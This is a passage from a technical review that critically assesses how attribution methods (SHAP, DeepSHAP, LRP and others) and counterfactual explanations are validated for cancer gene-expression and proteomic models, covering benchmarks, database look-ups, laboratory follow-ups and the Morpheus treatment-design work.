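Pooling also makes matches easier, because a gene that SHAP ranked highly for the thyroid counts as confirmed even if edgeR found it only for the testis. Within the same tissue, the two analyses agreed on 3,499 of the 4,841 entries, or 72%. Agreement was complete for the testis but below 25% for the junction between the oesophagus and the stomach, the tissue the network most often failed to recognise. Nearly all the unmatched genes had passed edgeR's significance test, but their expression differed by less than sixteenfold. Yap and colleagues suggest that the network may detect subtler signals than edgeR's filter allows, which is possible, but with thousands of samples even a tiny difference in expression can pass a significance test.

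A classifier can hardly separate tissues without using genes that differ between them, so this comparison mainly shows that SHAP was not returning noise. The genes' functions are more informative. Of the genes listed for only one tissue, those for the heart's atrial appendage included unusually many involved in building heart muscle fibres. Those for the thyroid were linked to iodine transport and thyroid hormone production.

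To check replication, Yap and colleagues tested the network on 126 samples of 21 tissues from a separate collection, the Human Protein Atlas. It misclassified only five, all fat samples that it labelled as breast, and two of those did come from the breast. The researchers then calculated new SHAP scores and compared each tissue's top 103 genes with the GTEx list. Between 20 and 63 genes matched, with a median of 41. Two random lists of 103 would share fewer than one gene on average, so this is good evidence that the explanations carry over to samples from other donors and laboratories. Because the researchers used the same network both times, the test doesn't show whether a second network, trained afresh, would have relied on the same genes.

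Yap and colleagues also grouped the test samples by similarity, using only the SHAP genes, and measured how well the groups matched the real tissues on a scale from 0 to 1. The SHAP genes scored 0.850, compared with 0.836 for all 18,884 genes and 0.824 to 0.834 for ten random sets of 2,423 genes. The margin was small because tissues differ in so many genes that almost any large set is enough to distinguish them.

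### Twenty genes in place of 58,043

Withnell and colleagues used a harder version of this test on cancer. After ranking the genes in their TCGA classifier with DeepSHAP, they retrained the model on small sets of genes and measured how often it still identified the correct category:

| Genes given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 58,043 | 96.85% |
| 20 highest-ranked | 87.07% |
| 20 at random | 56.10% |
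| 20 lowest-ranked | 1.68% |

Twenty genes out of 58,043 recovered most of the model's accuracy. The gene lists for single cancers were also fairly specific to those cancers. The top 20 genes for one tumour type gave an average F1 score of 0.90 for that type, compared with 0.46 for random genes. For all the other types, the same 20 genes raised the score only from 0.48 to 0.66.

These results are hard to explain if DeepSHAP scores are arbitrary. They show that the top genes carry information about tumour type, but much of that information is about the organ where the tumour grew. Random genes are also a weak baseline, and 20 genes chosen by an ordinary statistical test would be a stronger one.

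Tests on the same model give some evidence that the scores reflect what the network uses. The model compresses each patient's 58,043 readings into 128 numbers before classifying the sample, and DeepSHAP can rank these numbers as well as the genes. When Withnell and colleagues replaced the three most important numbers for a tumour type with values of the opposite sign, accuracy for that type fell by 96 percentage points on average. Doing the same to the three least important numbers had no effect. One of the 128 numbers differed strongly between men and women, although the researchers had removed the genes on the Y chromosome. DeepSHAP placed *XIST*, which helps to silence one of a woman's two X chromosomes, among the top five genes for that number. The other four are not on a sex chromosome and may rank highly because some cancers in TCGA occur only or mostly in women.

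Withnell and colleagues then compared their rankings with GeneCards, a database that compiles the genes associated with each disease from about 150 sources. They measured the match by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen gene that GeneCards lists for a cancer ranks above a randomly chosen gene that it does not. A random ranking scores 0.5. DeepSHAP averaged 0.795, gradient times input 0.776, GradientSHAP 0.768 and plain saliency 0.533.

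An AUC of 0.5 is too low a baseline for all these methods, because most of the 58,043 genes do not code for proteins and many of them are barely active. If 20,000 of the genes code for proteins, and these include every gene on the GeneCards list, a ranking that put the protein-coding genes first, in random order, would have an AUC of about 0.83 without any information about cancer. The low score for saliency does suggest that the choice of method matters. But showing that DeepSHAP finds cancer genes in particular would require its ranking to beat one based on a simple measure such as average expression.

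### Six methods on 15 cancers

*A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* (Zuo, Yang and Zhao, April 2026) makes a broader case. It compares integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, LRP and permutation importance on the same models. The data came from 6,248 TCGA patients in 15 cancer cohorts of 287 to 918 people each. The researchers kept 2,000 genes whose expression varied strongly between patients and trained networks to predict survival from them.

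For each cancer, they split the patients into five groups and trained five models, each with a different group held out. They did this ten times with new splits, which produced 50 models per cancer. The models were only moderately accurate, with a median concordance index of 0.622, where guessing would give 0.5. They then used each attribution method to list the top 100 genes for every model.

Zuo and colleagues judged the lists in three ways. They counted the prognostic genes, which were individually related to survival at p < 0.05 in a Cox regression, the standard method for relating a measurement to survival time. They looked up each gene in four databases and counted one hit for every database that contained it, so a list could score up to 400. They also measured the lists' stability with the Kuncheva index.

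The Kuncheva index is the overlap between two lists, corrected for the overlap that chance alone would produce:

K = (r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

Here k is the length of each list, n is the number of genes available and r is the number of genes shared by both lists. Two random lists share k²/n genes on average, which gives an index of 0, and identical lists give 1. With 100 genes drawn from 2,000, chance accounts for 100²/2,000 = 5 shared genes, so the index is (r − 5)/95. An index of 0.41 means the lists share about 44 genes, and an index of 0.02 means they share about 7.

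DeepSHAP reached a median of just over 0.41 in lower-grade glioma, a brain cancer, where it was the most stable method. Permutation importance had a median of about 0.02 across all the cancers. Any two models from the same five-way division share three quarters of the patients available for training, so lists from separate groups of patients would probably agree less than these figures show.

The medians across the 15 cohorts were as follows for the three methods that differed most:

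| Method | Prognostic genes in top 100 | Database hits | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 37.5 | second highest | highest |
| LRP | about 26 | 139.5 (highest) | third |
| Permutation importance | about 29 | 122 (lowest) | about 0.02 (lowest) |

Zuo and colleagues recommend DeepSHAP for discovering new prognostic genes and LRP for checking whether a model agrees with established knowledge. LRP's lists contained fewer distinct genes with any database support, but those genes appeared in more databases each, which suggests that LRP favours well-known cancer genes. The researchers advise against permutation importance because they think shuffling one gene's readings while leaving related genes unchanged creates combinations that never occur in living tissue, which makes the model's response to them meaningless.

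An overall score combines the three measures after rescaling each one so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. DeepSHAP scored 2.571 out of 3, LRP 1.692 and permutation importance 0.261. The rescaling widens small gaps. For example, 122 and 139.5 database hits become scores of 0 and 1.

### Does stability indicate validity?

The benchmark's most ambitious claim is that a stable explanation is likely to be biologically valid. Zuo and colleagues reason that a gene that affects survival should be useful in almost any sample of patients, so models trained on different samples should consistently use it. Noise differs between samples, so genes that a model picked up by chance should not recur.

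Their data give this some support. In lower-grade glioma and endometrial cancer, more accurate models had more stable explanations, with rank correlations above 0.7. More stable lists also contained more prognostic genes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. They conclude that stability can be a practical stand-in for biological validity, and that an accurate model with unstable explanations has probably fitted noise.

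The link between accuracy and stability was weak or absent in colorectal cancer, stomach cancer and one type of lung cancer, where the models predicted poorly. The adjustment for accuracy also leaves out another possible cause, which is that cancers differ in how many of their genes are related to survival. Where a large share of the 2,000 genes is prognostic, any list will contain many prognostic genes, and a strong common signal may also make the lists more stable.

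LRP is a more direct counterexample, because its lists were much more stable than those from permutation importance yet contained slightly fewer prognostic genes. A method can select the same genes repeatedly because of how it divides credit, whether or not those genes predict survival. A shared artefact can also make lists stable, while correlated genes can make them unstable by swapping places at the top.

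### What the worst method reveals

The results for permutation importance raise a question about the whole benchmark. Its lists overlapped hardly more than random ones, with an index of 0.02, but they still had 122 database hits, 87% of the best method's total. They also contained about 29 prognostic genes, compared with 37.5 for DeepSHAP.

One explanation is that these lists were close to random draws. In that case, about 29 of any 100 genes in the data would count as prognostic, and DeepSHAP would account for only the remaining eight or nine. This is plausible because in some cancers so many genes are related to survival that even randomly chosen sets predict it. The benchmark's best result, in lower-grade glioma, is also consistent with this. A median of 96 of DeepSHAP's top 100 genes were prognostic there, but that is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other 1,900 were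 too.

The other explanation is that permutation importance found relevant genes, but different ones each time. Then its 29 prognostic genes would be a real achievement, and instability would not mean that an explanation had captured noise. Either explanation is awkward for Zuo and colleagues, because the first reduces the advantage of their preferred method and the second undermines their argument about stability.

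A random baseline would settle the matter. This would involve repeatedly drawing 100 genes at random from the same 2,000 and counting the prognostic genes and database hits in each draw. The article's main text does not report one. The p < 0.05 threshold does not provide one either, because the five false positives it allows per 100 genes would be the right baseline only if no gene in the data were related to survival.

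The benchmark does support the narrower conclusion that the choice of attribution method affects how many survival-related genes are selected. On the same models and patients, DeepSHAP selected significantly more prognostic genes, in the statistical sense, than permutation importance or LRP. But these are associations within TCGA, which also supplied the training data, and a model trained to predict survival in those patients should favour genes related to their survival.

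### Looking up the genes

Many developers of classifiers support their explanations more informally, by searching for papers on the highest-ranked genes. *Hierarchical Pooling and Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* does this for a model that separates tumours from normal tissue. Among the model's top genes, earlier work links *ATP13A3* to survival in pancreatic cancer, *DGLUCY* to the progression of stomach cancer, and *LTN1* to the prognosis of ovarian cancer. *Dynamic multimodal survival prediction in multiple myeloma* (2026) justifies its integrated-gradients ranking gene by gene in the same way. The genes it connects to this bone marrow cancer include *PRPF8*, which helps cells edit their RNA, and *UBE2Q1*, part of their system for disposing of proteins.

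Such searches are weak confirmation because they rarely fail. Cancer researchers have studied thousands of genes, and a search usually counts a link to any cancer, through any mechanism and in either direction. CancerMine, one of the four databases in the survival benchmark, held 38,204 records of genes that papers associate with cancer, or almost two for every protein-coding gene, though the records are not evenly spread. In the benchmark, even the lists from permutation importance, which may have been nearly random, averaged 1.2 database hits per gene. Another of the databases, DGIdb, lists genes whose products interact with drugs, so a gene could have a hit there without any connection to cancer.

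Data preparation can make success even more likely. In *HallmarkGraph*, Zhang, Liu and Lai (2025) trained classifiers to recognise up to eight levels of tumour subtype and examined the 32 genes with the highest SHAP values. Most had altered expression in tumours and were related to clinical features of the disease. Before training, however, the researchers had restricted the input to 6,448 genes involved in ten "hallmarks" of cancer, such as invasion and the growth of blood vessels, so every gene SHAP could have chosen was already relevant to cancer by that definition. They also acknowledge that they had no independent dataset with comparable subtypes.

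If no papers link a top-ranked gene to cancer, researchers can present it as a new biomarker. But if known genes count as confirmation and unknown genes count as discoveries, no result can show that the ranking is wrong. A fair test would mix the top-ranked genes with low-ranked ones of similar expression and have someone search the literature for all of them without knowing which were which.

Researchers can test attribution methods without consulting the literature by adding variables with known effects to the data. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people. They added artificial variants with known effects, including some that acted only in combination with others, and an equal number of decoys with no effect. A method scores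 higher when it ranks the variants with effects highly and lower when it ranks decoys highly. Height is a different problem from cancer, but cancer researchers could use the same design with expression data.

### Known drug targets

Pharmacology also provides known answers against which to check attributions. Keyl, Keyl and colleagues (2025), in *Neural interaction explainable AI predicts drug response across cancers*, trained a network called NeurixAI to predict how 476 cancer cell lines respond to 1,135 drugs. Its inputs were the activity of 19,193 genes in each cell line and a description of each drug. The description showed which drugs have similar targets but not what those targets are, so the network had to learn from the experiments which genes mattered.

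The researchers then used LRP to rank the genes for each drug. For idasanutlin, which blocks the protein MDM2, the *MDM2* gene ranked above 99.99% of all genes. *ERBB2* ranked above 99.7% of genes for five drugs that inhibit EGFR, a protein closely related to the one *ERBB2* encodes. For idasanutlin and two chemotherapy drugs that work in other ways, *ERBB2* was in the bottom 10%, which shows that LRP does not simply put well-known cancer genes at the top of every list.

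LRP clearly missed one drug target, *MAP2K1*, which codes for one of the MEK proteins that MEK inhibitors block. The gene ranked in the bottom 20%, even though NeurixAI predicted the effects of MEK inhibitors better than those of any other drug class. LRP may still have described the network correctly. A drug's target can be essential to its effect without being more active in the cells that respond, and the target's activity would then not help a network predict the response from gene activity alone. Keyl and colleagues note that their associations do not imply causation, and the *MAP2K1* result shows that a causally important gene can still receive a low score.

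### A second group of patients

Some of the same researchers have tested whether attributions carry over from one set of patients to another. In *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Keyl, Keyl and colleagues trained a network to predict survival from 350 markers, including blood tests, medical history, body composition from CT scans and tumour mutations. The training data came from 15,726 patients with 38 types of cancer at a German hospital. They used LRP to divide each patient's predicted risk among the markers.

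For each marker, the researchers calculated a slope to summarise how its contribution to predicted risk changed with its value. In the German data, for instance, a high level of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, greatly increased a patient's predicted risk, while high muscle volume lowered it. The researchers then repeated the analysis on 3,288 lung cancer patients from a nationwide American database. For the markers they could compare, the two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.9.

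This is stronger evidence than agreement within TCGA, as the patients came from another country and another system of medical records. The slopes also correlated with those from ordinary Cox regression, at 0.93 in the German data and 0.97 in the American data. That supports the accuracy of the attributions, but a much simpler model would also have found the average effects. The network mainly adds information about how markers modify one another's effects. Keyl and colleagues found 1,373 significant interactions among 8,294 pairs of markers. High C-reactive protein raised the predicted risk most in patients with few platelets, a combination that they say nobody had described before. The interactions replicated less well than the single markers, with a correlation of 0.59.

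The German study had about 45 patients for every marker. The survival models in the 15-cancer benchmark had at most one patient for every two genes, and most classifiers of gene expression have a similar ratio. Attribution may work well with many patients per feature but poorly with so few, so we can't assume that the German study's success extends to lists of genes.

### Taking the top gene to the laboratory

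Experiments on living cells can test whether a gene does something, which no analysis of patient data can settle. A few groups have run such experiments. The developers of P-NET, a network for prostate cancer, tested one of its highlighted genes in cells. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, a 2026 review, describes the case of ProteinTalks, a model trained on measurements of how proteins in cells change after treatment. SHAP suggested that the gene *AKR1C3* helps cells resist a drug, and when the researchers silenced the gene with short RNA molecules, the result supported that role. The review calls this an "important exception" among attribution studies and credits both the unusually rich data and the follow-up experiment. It adds that SHAP values alone are still not evidence of mechanism.

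Nassif, Castven and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a liver cancer classifier in *Potential of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. They combined three datasets into 770 samples with 11,150 genes each, and trained networks to assign the samples to five stages between non-cancerous tissue and liver cancer. The most accurate network used 15 genes and was right 90.74% of the time. SHAP consistently gave the top rank to *DNAJB14*, a gene with no established connection to liver cancer. When the researchers inhibited it in the laboratory, tumour cells migrated and invaded less and formed fewer colonies.

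Advocates think attribution should work like this: a model is used to identify a gene that nobody was looking for, and an experiment then shows that tumour cells depend on it. The experiment is good evidence about *DNAJB14* but weaker evidence about SHAP, because a separate statistical filter had already reduced 11,150 candidate genes to 15 before SHAP ranked them. Cells also need many of their genes to grow and move, so inhibiting a gene with no special role in cancer can sometimes have similar effects. To find out how much the ranking contributed, Nassif and colleagues would have to inhibit some of the other 14 genes and a few that the filter had rejected, and see how often the tumour cells responded in the same way.

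## The case for counterfactual explanations

An attribution score divides the classifier's output for a patient among the genes. It doesn't show how far a gene's reading would have to change to alter the classification, or whether changing that gene alone would be enough. Advocates of counterfactual explanations think this is more useful to know. A counterfactual explanation is a copy of the patient's sample, changed as little as possible so that the classifier puts it in a different category. It can be put into words as, for example, "The classifier would have labelled this sample 'normal' if these three genes had been half as active."

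*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) illustrates counterfactual explanations with a rejected loan application. The applicant earns £35,000, and the model would have approved the loan at £50,000. An attribution score for salary would show that income counted against the applicant, but not how much they would need to earn.

A good answer to "why?" also depends on the alternative the person has in mind. An oncologist looking at a luminal B result may wonder why it wasn't luminal A, and the genes that distinguish those two subtypes may differ from those that separate luminal B from healthy breast tissue. An analyst using attribution can specify the alternative by choosing a suitable baseline, but many don't. A counterfactual search requires the analyst to name the alternative category before starting.

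A counterfactual explanation is easy to check, because anyone can run the altered sample through the classifier and see whether the prediction changes. Software documentation on JuliaHub lists "full fidelity to the black-box model" as an advantage over LIME and SHAP, since the search uses the classifier itself rather than a simplified approximation. The claim is right in a narrow sense, because the changed prediction is observed directly, not estimated. But it applies to one altered sample and may reveal little about how the model classifies other patients or responds to other changes.

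### Two genes, three classifiers

The two-gene classifier from earlier, min(1, a + b), shows what a counterfactual can add. The patient has a = b = 1, and an output of at least 0.5 means "tumour". Lowering either gene to 0 leaves the sum at 1, so no change to a single gene will flip the result. Both must fall until their sum is below 0.5, for example to 0.24 each, or to a = 0.4 and b = 0.08.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values gave both genes 0.5 in this classifier and in two others that work differently. Counterfactuals tell the three apart:

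| Classifier | Condition for "normal" | Fewest genes to change | Smallest total change (just over) |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | a + b below 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (a + b)/2 | a + b below 1 | 2 | 1 |
| a × b | a × b below 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The total change is the sum of the decreases in the two genes. In the third classifier, lowering one gene to just under 0.5 is enough.

### The search as an optimisation problem

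To find a counterfactual, a program looks for a sample c that gets the output the analyst wants while staying close to the patient's sample x. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explanation methods for medical images, describes the usual approach, which amounts to this:

choose c to minimise L(f(c), t) + λ × D(x, c)

Here t is the target output, L is a penalty for missing it, D is the distance between the two samples, and λ sets the weight given to that distance. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, used the squared difference between the output and the target for L, according to *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025).

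The choice of λ affects the counterfactual. Suppose the target in the two-gene example is 0, and D is the sum of the squared changes. With λ = 0.5, the best solution is a = b = 0.2, which gives an output of 0.4 and the classification "normal". With λ = 0.1, both genes fall to about 0.05, which is further than necessary. With λ = 1, the distance penalty is so large that the best solution is to leave the sample unchanged, and the search fails.

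Survival models need a different penalty because they have no categories to switch between. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* describes a method by Kovalev and colleagues that minimises

max(0, r − (E(c) − E(x))) + C × D(x, c)

where E is the predicted average survival time and C does the job of λ. If the analyst sets r to 12 months, the first term disappears once the altered sample has a predicted survival at least 12 months longer than the patient's. The analyst has to decide what gain is large enough to be interesting.

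Researchers judge counterfactuals by several criteria. A counterfactual is valid if the classifier puts it in the target category. It should also be close to the original sample (proximity) and differ from it in few features (sparsity). A plausible counterfactual resembles samples that could occur, so a profile in which a tumour expresses genes in a combination never seen in human tissue would be implausible.

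Which counterfactual is closest depends on how distance is defined. In the a × b classifier, if distance is the sum of the absolute changes, lowering one gene to 0.5 is a smaller change (0.5) than lowering both to 0.71 (0.59). With straight-line distance, lowering both is the smaller change (0.41 against 0.5). The first definition tends to produce sparse explanations, while the second tends to spread small changes over many genes. A counterfactual therefore doesn't need a baseline, but it does need a definition of distance, which is just as open to dispute. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses formal rules to reach a similar conclusion, that different sets of reasonable requirements lead to different kinds of counterfactual.

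### Ways of searching

A gradient-descent search, unlike training, keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the patient's gene values in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the quantity being minimised. This is fast, but the search can get stuck where the output has saturated. In the two-gene example, both slopes are 0 at a = b = 1, so a search that starts at the patient's own values never moves. Starting from a random point nearby helps only if that point lies below the cap.

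A simpler approach is to find the most similar real patient in the target category. The result is always plausible because the patient exists, and the method works with any classifier. But real patients are seldom similar enough. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) reports that good counterfactuals are rare among the real cases in a dataset, which is why the most popular methods generate artificial ones. The problem is severe for gene expression because even the closest normal sample will differ at least slightly from a tumour in nearly all of 20,000 genes. The comparison is therefore valid and plausible but far from sparse.

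Researchers can also search for counterfactuals using a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic samples. Its encoder compresses each sample into a short list of numbers, called its latent representation, and its decoder turns such a list back into a full sample. The program changes these numbers and decodes the result, so all the measurements change together in ways the model has learned from real data.

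Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, did this with microscope images of tumours. Their system, MoPaDi, compresses an image tile into 512 numbers, z, and shifts them in the direction d that raises the classifier's score for the target category:

new z = z + α × 512 × d

A larger α produces a larger change. Decoding the new numbers gives an image of similar tissue with the features that the classifier associates with the other category. The researchers then counted how many tiles had switched category, a necessary check because decoding can lose part of the change.

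Similar generators exist for gene expression. In *Adversarial generation of gene expression data*, Viñas, Andrés-Terré and colleagues (2021) trained one on 9,147 TCGA and GTEx samples from 15 tissues, with 18,154 genes each. An analyst chooses the donor's age and sex, the tissue, and whether it is cancerous, and the generator produces a matching profile. The artificial profiles kept the groupings of related genes found in real ones. The researchers also used the generator to propose causal biomarkers, though a model that reproduces correlations cannot confirm that they are causal.

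### Evidence from a tumour classifier

There is little evidence for counterfactuals on omics data. In their survey of explainable multi-omics models, Hussein and colleagues list studies that used SHAP, integrated gradients, attention weights and similar methods, but none that used counterfactual search. Existing work includes a workshop study, a master's thesis and a handful of related methods, several of which explain something other than a cancer classifier.

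The 2021 workshop study by Jain, Shah and colleagues, *Probing Decision Boundaries in Cancer Data Using Noise Injection and Counterfactual Analysis*, comes closest to the subject. It examined NT3, a benchmark network that distinguishes tumours from normal tissue using 60,483 RNA measurements per sample. For each sample, the researchers searched for a small change that would flip the network's classification. They recorded how much each measurement increased or decreased in a list called a perturbation vector. They then separated these vectors by category, clustered them, and looked for genes that stood out.

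Earlier research had linked *PLOD2*, the top gene on the list, to cancer cell migration, and had linked other genes on the list, such as *RGS5* and *TRRAP*, to various cancers. As with attribution, such links are weak support.

In a more informative test, the researchers added noise either to the genes that the counterfactuals had identified or to randomly chosen genes. The network's accuracy fell more steeply when the noise was added to the counterfactual genes. *Probing Cancer Model Decision Boundaries* (2026), a retrospective by one of the researchers, argues that this confirms that the network depends on those genes.

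That conclusion is reasonable for this network, but random genes are again an easy comparison. A tougher test would add the same amount of noise to the top genes from DeepSHAP, or from an ordinary comparison of tumour and normal tissue. If noise in the counterfactual genes still reduced the network's performance most, the search would have found something that simpler methods had missed.

In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *A counterfactual-based evaluation framework for machine learning models that use gene expression*, Radder (2024) suggests using counterfactuals to judge the classifier itself. The method uses the log fold change, the logarithm of the ratio between a gene's expression in two groups. Radder calculates it once for the real data and again for the original samples and their counterfactuals, then compares the two.

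Suppose a gene's expression averages 2 units in normal tissue and 8 in tumours, a fourfold difference (a log2 fold change of 2). If the counterfactuals that change the classifier's prediction from normal to tumour also raise the gene's expression strongly, the classifier has apparently learned the real difference. If they lower it, or leave it alone while changing genes that barely differ between the groups, the classifier may be relying on something else.

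A good counterfactual changes as little as possible. It may raise the gene from 2 to 3 units and stop because that is enough to cross the boundary, or leave the gene unchanged because changing another one was enough. We should therefore expect the comparison to show a mismatch in size even with an excellent classifier, but a mismatch in direction is more worrying. Radder also proposes a measure of how faithfully the counterfactuals represent the model, which helps with a related problem, that a strange counterfactual may come from a flaw in the search rather than in the classifier. The thesis presents the framework as a proof of concept.

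### Morpheus: from explanation to treatment design

The best-developed molecular work uses counterfactuals to look for treatments. Immunotherapy often fails in solid tumours because T cells, the immune cells that could attack the cancer, don't get into the tissue. *Identifying perturbations that boost T-cell infiltration into tumours via counterfactual learning* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2025) describes Morpheus, which searches for changes in a tumour's proteins that should draw T cells in.

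Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating counterfactual explanations of tumor spatial proteomes to discover effective strategies*, as revised in October 2023, describe the method in detail. Their data are images that map about 40 proteins across a slice of tumour. They divided each image into patches about 50 micrometres wide, erased the signals of one kind of T cell, and trained a network to predict from the remaining signals whether such cells had been there. For each patch without T cells, the program then looked for a change δ that would make the network predict them, by minimising the sum of

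- a prediction term, which falls as the predicted probability of T cells rises and levels off once the probability reaches the threshold
- a distance term, β × Σ|δⱼ| + Σδⱼ², whose first part favours changing few proteins
- a prototype term, θ × (squared distance between the altered patch and the most similar real patch that the network classifies as containing T cells).

The last term encourages plausible solutions. It also keeps moving the sample where the network's output is flat, so it would help with saturation like that in the two-gene example.

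Drugs cannot adjust protein levels pixel by pixel, so the researchers required each protein's level to change by the same percentage throughout a patch. They then took the median change over all patches as the recommendation for the tumour.

In the melanoma data, which came from 69 patients, the program could change only the 11 chemokines included in the images. Chemokines are proteins that guide the movement of cells. The solutions fell into two groups. In one, which contained more patients with stage IV disease, the program consistently raised CXCL9. In the other, which contained more stage III patients, it raised CXCL10 and lowered CCL18 and CCL22. Simple correlations with the presence of T cells would not have picked out these four chemokines, which supports the argument that a counterfactual search can find combinations that a gene-by-gene analysis misses.

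When the researchers applied the changes to images from 14 patients they had held back, the network predicted more T cells in nearly all of them, with a twentyfold increase in one tumour. But the search had used the same network to design the changes, so a change that exploits a flaw in the network would pass this test as easily as one that would attract real T cells. Žigutytė and colleagues guarded against this in MoPaDi by checking trends with independent classifiers.

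The prototype term probably influenced the recommendations for a second dataset, of bowel cancers that had spread to the liver. One group of patients had higher levels of a protein called CYR61, yet the program recommended blocking it only in the other group. Wang and colleagues suggest that removing so much CYR61 from the first group's samples would have taken them too far from any tissue in the training data. If so, the recommendation reflects both what might help the patient and which tissues the researchers had.

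### Different molecules for the same patients

Successive accounts of Morpheus list different chemokines for the same 69 melanoma patients. *Generating counterfactual explanations of tumor spatial proteomes to discover effective, combinatorial therapies* (Wang and Thomson, 2022) listed five in November 2022. A workshop listing for their work that year gives four, only two of which are among those five, although the archived abstract of the workshop paper lists the same five as the November paper. The list for the 2025 paper comes from a university announcement, *Causal AI Model Identifies New Combination Therapies for Cold Tumors* (Koivula and Strazhnik, 2025).

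| Account | Chemokines | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Thomson, November 2022 | CXCL9, CXCL10, CXCL12, CCL19, CCL8 | CCL8 down, the rest up |
| Wang and Thomson, workshop listing | CCL4, CXCL12, CXCL13, CCL8 | not given |
| Wang and colleagues, October 2023 | CXCL9, CXCL10, CCL18, CCL22 | CXCL9 and CXCL10 up, the others down |
| Koivula and Strazhnik, 2025 | CXCL9, CXCL10, CCL18, CCL22 | not given |

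Together, the lists contain nine of the 11 chemokines measured. The workshop list shares none with the final list, and the November list shares two, close to the average of 1.8 expected if lists of five and four were drawn at random from the 11. The predicted increase in T cells across the whole cohort was nevertheless tenfold in both 2022 accounts.

The method appears to have changed between versions, so these differences don't prove that it is unstable. Both 2022 abstracts recommend one combination for all patients, whereas the 2023 version has separate strategies for two groups. The last two lists agree with each other, and CXCL9 and CXCL10 are well known for attracting T cells. Still, very different combinations have achieved a large predicted benefit, so such a prediction doesn't guarantee that the molecules are the right ones.

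Laboratory results are better evidence. According to Koivula and Strazhnik, the final combinations significantly outperformed standard single treatments, such as antibodies against PD-1, when the researchers tested them on human cancer and immune cells. This is a success for the approach, and few explanation methods have got this far. The result would be more convincing if combinations that the network rated poorly had failed in the same experiment, because several active molecules might beat one antibody even if no counterfactual search had selected them. The team's next step is to test the treatments in mice with human tumours and human immune systems.

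### Counterfactual paths and newer work

*Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (Pfeifer, Krzyzinski and colleagues, 2023) uses flipped predictions to rank genes. Its program picks a sequence of genes and shuffles their values among the patients, one gene after another, until enough predictions change. This sequence is called a counterfactual path, and genes that appear in many short paths rank highly. Unlike an ordinary counterfactual, a path doesn't aim for the smallest change and doesn't explain any one patient's result.

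Pfeifer and colleagues applied the method to 981 TCGA breast cancers with 8,469 genes each. Their classifier of 1,000 decision trees separated luminal A tumours from other subtypes with an AUC of 0.93. They generated 10,000 paths of up to ten genes by following known protein interactions, and only 118 of the paths counted as counterfactual. The top three genes were *LAT*, *RANBP1* and *KDM5B*. Used individually to classify the tumours, they had AUCs of 0.49, 0.73 and 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5.

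A gene can be useless alone but matter in combination with others, and groups of a top gene and its direct partners did better, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.82. However, the 118 paths had at most ten genes each, which gives no more than 1,180 entries for 8,469 genes. A gene could therefore reach the top of the ranking with very few appearances, some of them due to chance. In simulations, the method was also slightly worse than SHAP at explaining a model when the important features were correlated, as they usually are in expression data.

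CLARUS, an interactive platform, lets users manually remove a gene or a connection from a patient's molecular network and see how the prediction changes. The prediction comes from a graph neural network, a type of model designed for network data.

More recent omics work tends to use generative models. *Counterfactual Diffusion Modeling Enables Spatially Targeted Reprogramming of Tissue Microenvironments* (2026) applies one to maps of molecular activity in tumour tissue. To make cells more like a chosen type, it subtracts the average latent representation of cells not of that type from the average for cells of that type, then shifts other cells' representations in the resulting direction. The researchers also tried random directions of the same length and shuffled versions of the original, but only the original produced the expected immune changes. This rules out the possibility that any shift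 of that size would have produced them, which is easy to overlook when the results look biologically sensible.

Image researchers have gone further with such checks. *CPathOGen* (2026) generates tissue images in which one property changes at a time, such as the size of cell nuclei or the number of immune cells, to test which properties affect a pathology model. The tests include changes that shouldn't matter, such as rotating the image. An equivalent test for expression data might alter a sample the way processing in a different laboratory would, to check whether the classifier's prediction changes.

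### When the smallest change is noise

Critics point out that searching for a minimal change is almost the same as searching for an adversarial example, an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model makes a mistake. *FIMAP*, by Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, uses this similarity to calculate feature importance from minimal adversarial changes.

A classifier with thousands of inputs is especially vulnerable to small changes spread across many of them. Suppose a simple model adds up measurements of 20,000 genes, each in standard deviations and each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. A raw score of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability of "tumour", and a score of −1 to 27%. Lowering the score from 1 to −1 through a single gene would require moving that gene by 200 standard deviations, which is absurd. But moving every gene by just 0.01 standard deviations in the right direction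 also lowers the score by 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2. These shifts are far too small to matter biologically, and the patient still has the same tumour.

Straight-line distance strongly favours the change to all 20,000 genes, at 1.4 against 200. The sum of the absolute changes is 200 in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between them.

When a model overfits, it fits the noise in its training data and the boundary between categories runs closer to the training samples (*Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*, 2025), so smaller changes are enough to cross it. Models trained on far more genes than patients are prone to overfitting, so omics classifiers may have counterfactuals that are very close to the patient's data and provide almost no information about cancer.

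Advocates have two replies. First, for someone checking a model, a meaningless change that flips the prediction is an important discovery. The retrospective on NT3 argues that a drug-response model isn't ready for clinical use if ordinary measurement noise flips its predictions. Second, someone interested in biology can require counterfactuals to be plausible, using a prototype term or a generative model. This helps, but plausibility is hard to judge. People can see when an altered photograph looks wrong, but nobody can look at 20,000 expression values and tell whether they could belong to a real patient. Viñas and colleagues also raise this difficulty.

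### Genes that move together

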